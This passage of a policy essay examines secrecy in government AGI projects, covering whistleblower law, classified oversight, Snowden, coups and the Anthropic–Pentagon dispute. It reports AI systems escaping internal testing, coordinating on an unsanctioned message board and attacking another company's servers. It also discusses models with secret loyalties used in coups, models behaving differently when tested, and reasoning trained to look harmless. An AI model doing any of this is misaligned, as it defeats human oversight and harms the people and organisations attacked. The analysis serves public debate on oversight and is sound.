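Congress has considered a stronger American rule but has not adopted it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described these protections as a proposal in late August. The Great American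 AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, also has whistleblower provisions but would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Real events in 2026 came close to the invented case. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral, and within days Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development in an essay, though the resignation may not have prompted it. Coxon could address the public directly, and an employee who does that without revealing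 trade secrets risks a career and perhaps a lawsuit, but not prison.

### The same warning in a classified project

Now suppose she has the same evidence but works on a secret government project. She can't show it to a professor who might understand it, or even to her own lawyer unless the lawyer has clearance.

She also loses most of her earlier protections. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU directive leaves national security and the law on classified information untouched. She could therefore lose much of her protection without changing jobs if her company took on the work under a government contract.

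The federal rules that replace them depend on where the project sits. For example, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a civil servant in the Department of Energy, and it already applies to substantial and specific dangers to public safety. She could give classified evidence to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. But Aschenbrenner's joint venture would employ most of its researchers through companies, and contractors depend on separate, patchier rules. A bill to strengthen those rules, including for reprisals ordered by a federal employee, reached the House floor on 30 November 2026. The bill passed a voice vote, but a member objected that too few members were present and the House postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

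If the project belonged to an intelligence agency, she would use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Despite its name, the act as passed contained no ban on retaliation. It set out a route to Congress:

1. She takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. This can be a serious problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy.
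2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
4. If the inspector general rejects it, she may approach the committees herself, but she must give notice first and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely.

Three weeks is much shorter than the EU's three months, and her training run is a month away. But somebody has to judge whether she is right. Her managers would describe the complaint as a technical disagreement among experts, and an inspector general without AI specialists would probably have to ask the project's own staff about it.

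In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade agencies to punish people with clearances for reporting through approved channels, whether by acting against their jobs or their clearances. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. A whistleblower whose agency rejects her claim of retaliation can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it, but she has no right to take the claim to court. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the head of the agency decides whether to adopt it.

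### Losing a clearance

A classified project can force out a troublesome engineer without dismissing her, by suspending the clearance she needs to do her work.

The Supreme Court made security clearance decisions very hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base for Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a former drinking problem, then removed him from his job, which required one. He appealed to the board that reviews the dismissal of civil servants. The Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures and whether the job needed a clearance, but not whether the Navy had been right to deny him one. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgement for the executive.

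Egan wasn't a whistleblower, but in 2000 a federal appeals court applied the ruling in his case to a State Department employee who claimed that officials had suspended his clearance as a reprisal. The court wouldn't examine the claim because that would have required examining the reasons for the suspension. The 2014 law lets inspectors general examine such reasons. The Supreme Court also left Congress room to provide for outside review and hasn't said that the Constitution forbids it.

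| | Company in California | Company in the EU | Secret intelligence project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can she tell? | Superiors, attorney general, federal authority | Employer, national authority, AI Office | Superiors, inspector general, then two committees of Congress |
| What must she report? | A catastrophic danger or a breach of law | A breach of EU law | An "urgent concern" |
| What if her employer punishes her? | She can sue, and the employer must justify itself | The same | A panel can recommend a remedy |
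| What if nobody acts? | She can resign and speak, at some legal risk | She can go public, with protection in some cases | She can resign, but the secrets still bind her |

### If she goes to the press

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. It has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and judges have generally kept defendants from telling juries why they leaked. If the engineer gave her test results to a newspaper, a court could convict her without considering whether the model was dangerous. Canada's secrecy law allows a public-interest defence, but only for revealing an offence, so it wouldn't help someone who exposed an honest mistake.

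The newspaper would be in a stronger position. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the press from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, had worked out the design from unclassified reading and interviews. Judge Robert Warren was reluctant to restrain the press, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish worthless. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows such injunctions.

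The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, describing much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. An injunction achieves little once outsiders can work out a secret for themselves. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, though this doesn't prove that the judge was foolish, because building a bomb takes much more than a design. AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so officials trying to stop an article about a secret model would face the tougher standard of 1971.

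### How the official channels have worked

In the most famous complaint to go through the intelligence channel, an intelligence official reported on 12 August 2019 that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it two weeks later to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire was supposed to forward it to Congress within seven days, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. Justice Department lawyers advised that the complaint wasn't an "urgent concern" because it didn't involve an intelligence activity.

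The channel worked in the end because Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed. After a public dispute, Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the official had filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate later acquitted him. Agencies protected the official's identity, though politicians and news sites circulated a name. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

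This is partly encouraging for the engineer, because a complaint against the most powerful person in the country reached Congress without a leak of classified information. But it took twice as long as the law allows, and her training run would have started by then. It also depended on an inspector general willing to risk his job and on members of Congress able to create a public scandal. They could do that because anyone can understand a phone call asking for a favour. A dispute over whether a model recognizes when it is being tested would be harder to explain, and the committees might not be allowed to explain it.

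Kokotajlo gives another reason for pessimism in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the leaders of a secret project to tell the President about it early, if only to protect themselves. A President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew about it would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could then help discredit the warning. This is a guess about how presidents would react, but Trump did compare the Ukraine whistleblower's sources to spies.

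Less famous complaints have had poor results. In 2018 Kevin Poulsen reported in the Daily Beast on an unpublished official review of 190 claims of retaliation at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had decided in the employee's favour only once, in a case that took 742 days. Some of the other claims were surely weak, though outsiders don't know how many. Even so, an engineer who knew this record would have good reason to keep quiet.

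### Snowden

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), bypassed the official channels and gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first story revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all calls made by customers of Verizon, a telephone company. Other stories exposed surveillance aimed at foreigners.

Reviewers and courts largely sided with Snowden on the bulk collection of phone records. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that the programme lacked a viable legal basis. The board couldn't identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorize the programme, and Congress ended the bulk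 collection that year. Another appeals court found it illegal in 2020.

Secrecy had kept that question out of open court. About three months before the leak, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. Once the Verizon order was public, Verizon customers could show that the order applied to them.

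The same oversight board, however, found in July 2014 that the main surveillance programme aimed at foreigners, which Snowden had also exposed, was broadly lawful and valuable. A House committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. He and journalists who worked with him dispute parts of that account. Snowden faces Espionage Act charges and lives in Russia.

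Snowden has said that he raised his concerns internally. The NSA released one email, in which he asked a legal question and made no complaint. A formal complaint would probably have achieved nothing, because judges on the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the phone programme and the intelligence committees knew about it. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that Snowden could have come to him and that the agency might then have explained his misunderstandings. Two years later, a review panel set up under Obama's directive found that Ellard had retaliated against a whistleblower.

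The engineer would have the same problem as Snowden. Official channels work best for reporting people who break the rules, but she objects to a judgement that everyone in authority has approved.

### Sagar's dilemma

The political theorist Rahul Sagar explains in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) why state secrecy is so hard to oversee. States need some secrecy, but those who control it can use it to hide their own abuses. Courts tend to defer to officials, who know more about security than judges do. Congressional committees can review secrets, but only in private, so voters can't tell whether they do it well. That leaves unauthorized disclosure as perhaps the only check that the executive doesn't control.

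But leakers are unaccountable too. Nobody elected them, they may know only some of the facts, and they may have private or partisan motives. Anonymous leakers are even harder to hold to account. A society that relies on leaks to stop officials from abusing secret power gives another kind of secret power to anyone willing to break the law.

Sagar doesn't think anyone can eliminate the dilemma, but he says when a leak may be justified. It should reveal a real abuse of authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, do no disproportionate harm to public safety, and disclose as little as possible. The leaker should also come forward by name, so others can judge the motive.

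The engineer would probably fail this test, even if she were right about the model. Her managers have made an honest mistake rather than abused their authority, and her evidence is a handful of odd results that reasonable people read differently. Sagar's conditions suit a programme that breaks the law, like the collection of phone records, much better than one that misjudges a technical risk. Extending them to cover grave danger as well as abuse, as Grassley's bill does for lawful reports, would allow many more leaks, including many by people who were wrong.

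### When the leak could be the disaster

Defenders of secrecy can make a much stronger argument against AI leaks than they could against Snowden. His documents may have helped terrorists and foreign spies, but a leak from an AI project might endanger civilization by giving a reckless rival the one idea it lacked. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could pass on such an idea in ten minutes. An engineer who blows the whistle might do this unintentionally, because explaining why her managers have misread a test could mean explaining how the model was built.

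The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that 500 people have access, and that each has an independent 0.2 percent chance over the project's life of wrongly concluding that a harmful leak is justified. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 percent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits. They suggest that people in this position give weight to their colleagues' decision not to act on similar information.

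This is a good reason for harsh penalties for leaking weights or training methods, whatever the motive, but a weaker reason for treating every disclosure alike. Revealing that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test wouldn't help anyone train a better model, though news of a powerful secret model might make rivals hurry. Kokotajlo expects project leaders and White House officials to exaggerate the cost of openness, and points out that arguments about safety wouldn't speed up a rival's work. The advice to trust one's colleagues also works badly in a compartmentalized project, because their silence is evidence only if they have seen the same results, and most of them haven't.

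People who fear leaks also have reason to want lawful channels that work, since an employee who can get a fair hearing is less likely to go to the press. For the engineer, such a channel would mean someone outside her chain of command who had a clearance, understood AI, and could delay a training run for a few weeks while others repeated the tests. No existing law provides such an official. The Gladstone study would add a duty to report such concerns.

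Even a perfect channel is useful only if there are people to use it. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to do more and more of the research in a secret project, so it would need fewer human staff than earlier secret projects did. A smaller staff means fewer people who could leak, but also fewer who might notice what the engineer noticed.

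## Whether secret power can answer to a democratic public

An engineer with a good case for delay still needs someone above the project who can order it. For a government project, that means Congress, the courts and ultimately the voters. Aschenbrenner prefers a government project partly because these institutions have restrained powerful people before, although they did so mostly in public.

### The argument from tested institutions

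The American military could already seize power. Situational Awareness points out that it could kill nearly every civilian in the country, and that nobody keeps it in check by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. Aschenbrenner adds that it was an enormous achievement for governments to have the biggest guns, because people could then settle disputes in court instead of fighting.

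American history offers good examples of powerful officials submitting to legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills because he thought a strike would endanger the troops. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power. Truman gave the mills back, although the Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling. A year earlier, he had dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the country's most famous general, for publicly opposing his policy, and MacArthur accepted the order and went home.

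The companies' record is short and much worse. When Aschenbrenner writes that their governance failed its first test, he presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that nobody designed company governance to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the power would belong to the company's largest shareholders.

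This is a strong argument, though constitutions have a less reassuring record outside the United States. Chile's army had mostly stayed out of politics for four decades when it overthrew the elected president in 1973. The American examples also depended on publicity. Truman announced the seizure of the mills, so their owners knew whom to sue. But when President Nixon began bombing Cambodia in 1969, the military falsified its records to hide the targets. Most members of Congress got confirmation only in 1973, and until then they could hardly vote to stop bombing that the government hadn't acknowledged.

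| Restraint | What it depends on | In a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters know roughly what the government has done | Fails for hidden decisions |
| Courts | Someone can show that the government has harmed them | Rarely works, because few people could prove it |
| Congress's control of money | Members know what they are paying for | Works only through the members who know |
| Civilian command | Officers obey the elected leader | Works, but restrains the officers, not the leader |
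| Refusal of unlawful orders | Those who receive the order recognize it as unlawful | Works without outsiders, as long as the order needs people |

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's remark that Congress and the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project is almost right. Truman didn't know while he was vice president, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, belonged to the small group that advised President Roosevelt on the bomb from 1941. A few members of Congress knew too.

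At first the War Department paid for the project with money that Congress had voted for other or very general purposes, under headings such as "expediting production". By early 1944 the sums were too large for this to continue without help from Congress. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush explained the project to three leaders of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, and asked for the money. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without a public explanation. In June, officials briefed four senators, also from both parties.

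Even if those seven confided in a few senior colleagues, about 98 percent of the 531 members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The seven also had no say in whether to start the project, because the government was already building the huge plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state.

Members of Congress who asked questions usually agreed to stop. In June 1943 Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in the war effort, and his staff had noticed the enormous works at Hanford. Stimson telephoned Truman to say he was one of the few people who knew what they were for, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Officials also talked Representative Albert Engel out of inspecting Oak Ridge, though they let him and four colleagues visit in 1945. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president and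 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The briefings are evidence that a few legislators can keep a secret, but weak evidence that they can control a project. A defender of secrecy can fairly say that the briefings worked, since leaders of both parties kept the secret and most Americans later approved of what they had paid for. But the members who knew had little expert help and could not consult voters, and they trusted Stimson, who deserved it.

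The government couldn't hide Aschenbrenner's project from Congress the way it hid the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of American spending on the war, whereas he expects Congress to appropriate trillions. Members would know the project existed and could refuse to fund it. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would add a public hearing about who they are. But the Senate would normally confirm them at the start, before anyone knew what decisions they would face.

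### Secrets that citizens know about

It matters to political theorists whether a project is itself hidden or is known but has hidden contents. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow if the public knows that the government is withholding something, and deep if the public doesn't know there is a secret at all. Citizens can demand that officials justify or release a secret only if they know it exists. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The Manhattan Project was a very deep secret until August 1945. A superintelligence project would probably be a shallow one, because its energy use would give it away, but it could contain deep secrets, such as a plan to use the system in a way that nobody outside the project suspected.

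The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the basic problem in his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy". Citizens can't judge some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). Before Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Most Americans would probably have approved, but the government couldn't ask them, because Japan would then have changed its codes. The government could only guess that they would approve.

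Thompson's answer was "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public can openly debate the rules for keeping secrets, even though it can't debate each secret. For example, a town can decide whether to allow unmarked police cars without learning which cars they are. Similarly, voters and their representatives could decide what kinds of information an AI project may withhold, who may see it and when the project must release it.

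*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), a philosophical defence of state secrecy, builds on this answer. Democratic laws bind even people who disagree with them or have never read them, because the laws' authority comes from how a legislature makes them. Citizens can therefore authorize officials to make some decisions in secret, within limits the citizens set, if somebody can check that the officials respect those limits. The defence covers only shallow secrets, because a rule against looking for certain information can't guide people who have never heard of the rule.

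This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a democracy can have no secrets. It could easily justify hiding an AI project's model weights and training methods, since voters can understand why those should be secret without seeing them. It is less convincing for the project's most important decisions, because it relies on later disclosure and oversight by a committee with access to the secrets to check officials.

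Later disclosure restrains officials only if the public will still have power over them. The Netherlands opens its secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, depending on the file. That works because Dutch voters will still be choosing their government when the files open. Forethought's note on world government describes how voters could lose that power. If an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could gain enough of a lead to become the effective government of the world. It could then hand power back, but that would be its own choice. If it kept power, people who learned 25 years later how it had taken over could not vote it out.

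An oversight committee can act sooner. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* recommends including opposition members, and cites Germany's committee on the intelligence services, which the majority and the opposition take turns chairing. But committees depend on the people they oversee for information. A committee overseeing an AI project would also need the power to stop an irreversible step before the project takes it, a power that intelligence committees lack if they mainly receive reports.

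Open debate about the rules may also fail if the government controls the facts. Chinen recalls the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Americans argued at length about going to war but couldn't check the facts that mattered most. The government based its case partly on classified information about Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and its claims about both turned out to be false. Officials running an AI project could create the same problem by announcing that China was two months behind and that there was no time for a pause. Voters couldn't check this, and officials who wanted to continue would have a reason to believe it.

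### When the secret is who will rule

Immanuel Kant proposed a test in 1795: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle, not to every detail of the action. Police who plan to raid a mafia's houses on Tuesday can't announce the day, but this doesn't make the raid unjust. By the same reasoning, an AI project may hide its defences against hackers, but it may not secretly intend to keep the governing party in power for ever.

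Kant's own examples show a weakness in his test, which is whether someone could announce a principle without ruining the plan. He thinks a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death. According to the encyclopedia, the stronger a despot is, the more principles may pass. A government with the only superintelligence might be able to announce almost anything, because nobody could stop it. On this reading, the test gives people the least protection when they need it most. Kant also appealed to what an ideal, rational public would accept, which is a better standard here.

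John Rawls gave a different reason for publicity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he required that the principles governing a society's basic institutions be public, so that all citizens know them and know that the others accept them. People live their whole lives under these institutions, and he thought a just society shouldn't depend on their holding false beliefs about how it works. His requirement covers institutions such as the constitution, the courts and the system of property. It doesn't forbid secret weapons or military plans, which normally leave those institutions unchanged.

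Rawls's requirement, extended to AI, gives a useful way to divide a project's secrets. Suppose that AI systems come to enforce the law, run much of the economy and decide who may build other AI systems. The instructions that settle whom those systems obey would then in effect be part of the constitution. On Rawls's view, the instructions would have to be public, even if the project kept the weights and training methods secret for decades. A defender of secrecy might reply that publishing the instructions would help attackers find loopholes. That risk is real, but countries have long accepted a similar one by publishing their laws, which people also search for loopholes.

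Forethought suggests that an AI project run by several governments adopt only temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. Intelsat, the international satellite organization, began this way. This approach would spare officials from settling the world's future in a hurry. But the agreement would bind only if whoever controlled the AI couldn't refuse to renegotiate.

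### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Rulers who want to break the law have always needed helpers. *AI-enabled coups* explains that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Their power to refuse is the last restraint in the table above, and the only one that limits a leader without outsiders knowing what is happening.

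*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation in a seizure of power, even in an established democracy. The most obvious way is to replace the helpers with AI systems loyal to whoever runs the institution. Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI can do the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real people aren't independent, since soldiers watch what the others do, and plenty of coups have succeeded with thousands taking part. Still, it is hard to dispute that needing fewer people makes it less likely that someone will refuse and raise the alarm.

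AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone who helps to train a model might make it serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If the army, the police and the ministries all used copies of that model, the copies might pass every test and then act together in a coup. The plotter would have to corrupt the model only once, instead of recruiting many people who might each betray the plot.

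The third danger is that a few senior people in a project or a government might have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup. Their opponents would have weaker tools and might not know what they were facing.

All of this could happen in a private company or in a government project, but secrecy makes each part easier. A closed project gives only its members access by design. Fewer people could audit a model for secret loyalties, and those who trained it might also choose the auditors. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that include rules against misuse, audits, and sharing the most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government that had merged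 all the country's laboratories into one could do that only by using foreign AI.

AI might also strengthen the restraint. A project could train its systems to refuse unlawful orders, and threats to family, which can make a human soldier obey, would not work on them. An army of such systems might be harder to misuse than a human one. But whoever controls the training can change what the systems refuse, so outsiders would need a way to check that they would still refuse unlawful orders.

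### A chief executive or a head of government

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists three ways to seize power with AI. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. A company's chief executive would have to build a force secretly or supply the government with AI systems that have hidden loyalties. A head of government already has an army, and can use lawful powers to appoint loyal officials and weaken opponents one step at a time.

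Forethought's note argues that a company is the least likely kind of AI project to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more power, can monitor it, and can take it over. A government's own project doesn't face those constraints, though other countries might still restrain it with threats. Even so, the note favors a government-led project over a private one, because governments are more legitimate and have more experience of sharing power. It favors a group of democracies over a single country, so that the others can object if one turns authoritarian. It presents these views as tentative and doesn't claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

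The comparison depends on two probabilities that people often confuse: the chance that a leader tries to seize power and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive has a 5 percent chance of trying and a 10 percent chance of succeeding against a watchful government. Suppose also that a head of government who controls the only AI project has a 2 percent chance of trying but a 50 percent chance of succeeding.

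| Who controls the most capable AI | Chance of trying | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chief executive | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One head of government | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Four chief executives | 5% each | 10% each | About 2% |
| Four chief executives who keep each other in check | 5% each | 4% each | About 0.8% |

In this example the head of government is the more trustworthy person but still the greater danger. Four companies are more dangerous still, unless competition makes it harder for any one of them to succeed, in which case they are slightly safer than the government. Someone who thinks a company could easily defeat the state should therefore prefer Aschenbrenner's project, while several companies are the better choice for someone who thinks a president with superintelligence would face almost no resistance.

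The table leaves out the danger that a head of government and a chief executive could work together. A joint venture behind security clearances would give them a place to do it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude is a small, real test of both fears. The facts appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the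 mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

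The government had a serious point, because a military that relies on one company's AI has to trust whoever trains it. Nobody elected Anthropic, and Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An official memorandum also cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards, which is the buyer's version of the worry about secret loyalties.

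But Anthropic's veto was weak, because the restrictions existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Instead of accepting, the government tried to cut the company off from a large share of its customers.

Two courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Even after those actions, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company, saying they were "very close".

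On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the 2–1 ruling. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, even if it cannot access the Pentagon's copy. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

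The appeals court's ruling still stands, but it may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

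So far the dispute gives more reason to worry about the government's power than the company's. Anthropic delayed a contract, while the government put much of the company's business at risk, and one court has let part of the punishment stand. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance does roughly what *AI-enabled coups* expects soldiers and officials to do when a leader abuses power. If the state can punish that refusal severely, fewer companies will refuse. Someone who mainly fears chief executives can reply that Anthropic was defending limits many people support, and that the next company to claim a veto might have worse aims.

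The institutions that were tested partly worked. A judge ruled against the President and the Secretary of Defense on a question of national security, as the Supreme Court had in 1952. She could do so because a company had a contract, a reason to sue and emails to show the court. Voters could read both sides' arguments and decide for themselves. If the government had built Claude itself, in secret, it could have dropped the two restrictions without anyone outside learning that they had existed.

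## What could be kept secret while the rest stays open to scrutiny

The two restrictions that Anthropic fought over were a few lines in a contract, and China learned nothing about how to train Claude from the public argument about them. There is a stronger case for keeping the company's model weights secret. Anyone who thinks a safe transition requires secrecy therefore has to say what the project must hide, and show that hiding less wouldn't be enough.

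Nick Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, but he worries about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, would bring rivals closer together, and a leader with rivals close behind can't use a safety method that slows it down without losing its lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months for extra testing. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to three months, a rival would overtake it before the testing was done.

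Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in both the short and the long run. He adds that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolize the technology, a point that advocates of a closed project tend to leave out. He was writing when leading labs still published most of their research. A rival today needs an enormous number of chips as well as ideas, so publishing an idea probably helps fewer rivals than it would have then.

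### Six things a project might hide

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a thief can remove the system's safeguards and the theft can't be reversed, while the public would lose little if the weights stayed secret. Outside researchers would learn a lot from having the weights, but they could learn much of it through supervised access. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo suggests that companies let at least ten thousand outside researchers look for misalignment in every model still in internal use, under heavy monitoring. That many accounts could also collect a lot of answers to train another model on (distillation). This access wouldn't help researchers who need to examine a model's inner workings, but the project could invite some of them to work on its premises.

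Algorithmic secrets are nearly as valuable to a rival. If one insight makes training ten times more efficient, as researchers told Harris and Harris it might, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can catch up by learning it. Most citizens would gain nothing from reading the method, but specialists may need to know something about the training to judge whether a system is safe. For example, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is going to do, so its written reasoning becomes poor evidence of how it will act. A project could disclose that it had trained a model this way without disclosing the rest of its method, though people will disagree about how much it should disclose.

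It is harder to decide whether capability results should be secret, which is why Bostrom says only that openness about them might be harmful. If a project announces that its system can do most of a researcher's job, rivals learn that this is possible and roughly how far behind they are, but the public also learns that it has less time to prepare than it thought. Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. Hospitals and banks could use those months to repair their software, and legislators could use them to hold hearings. A project could publish its scores without its methods, or publish them a few weeks late. It should withhold details such as the specific software flaws a model has found until somebody has fixed them.

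A safety case gives a rival less of an advantage. It mostly argues that a system won't cause a disaster, and a rival who copies its arguments may build a safer system, which would be good for everyone. The main danger is that an attacker will learn which safeguards are weak, so some passages may have to stay secret, as when Anthropic redacted evidence in METR's assessment.

A company can reveal a lot about how its AI systems failed without releasing their weights, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August explaining why its safeguards had failed. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own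 analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same behaviour. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and the reports came only after the models had attacked another company, from which OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack for long.

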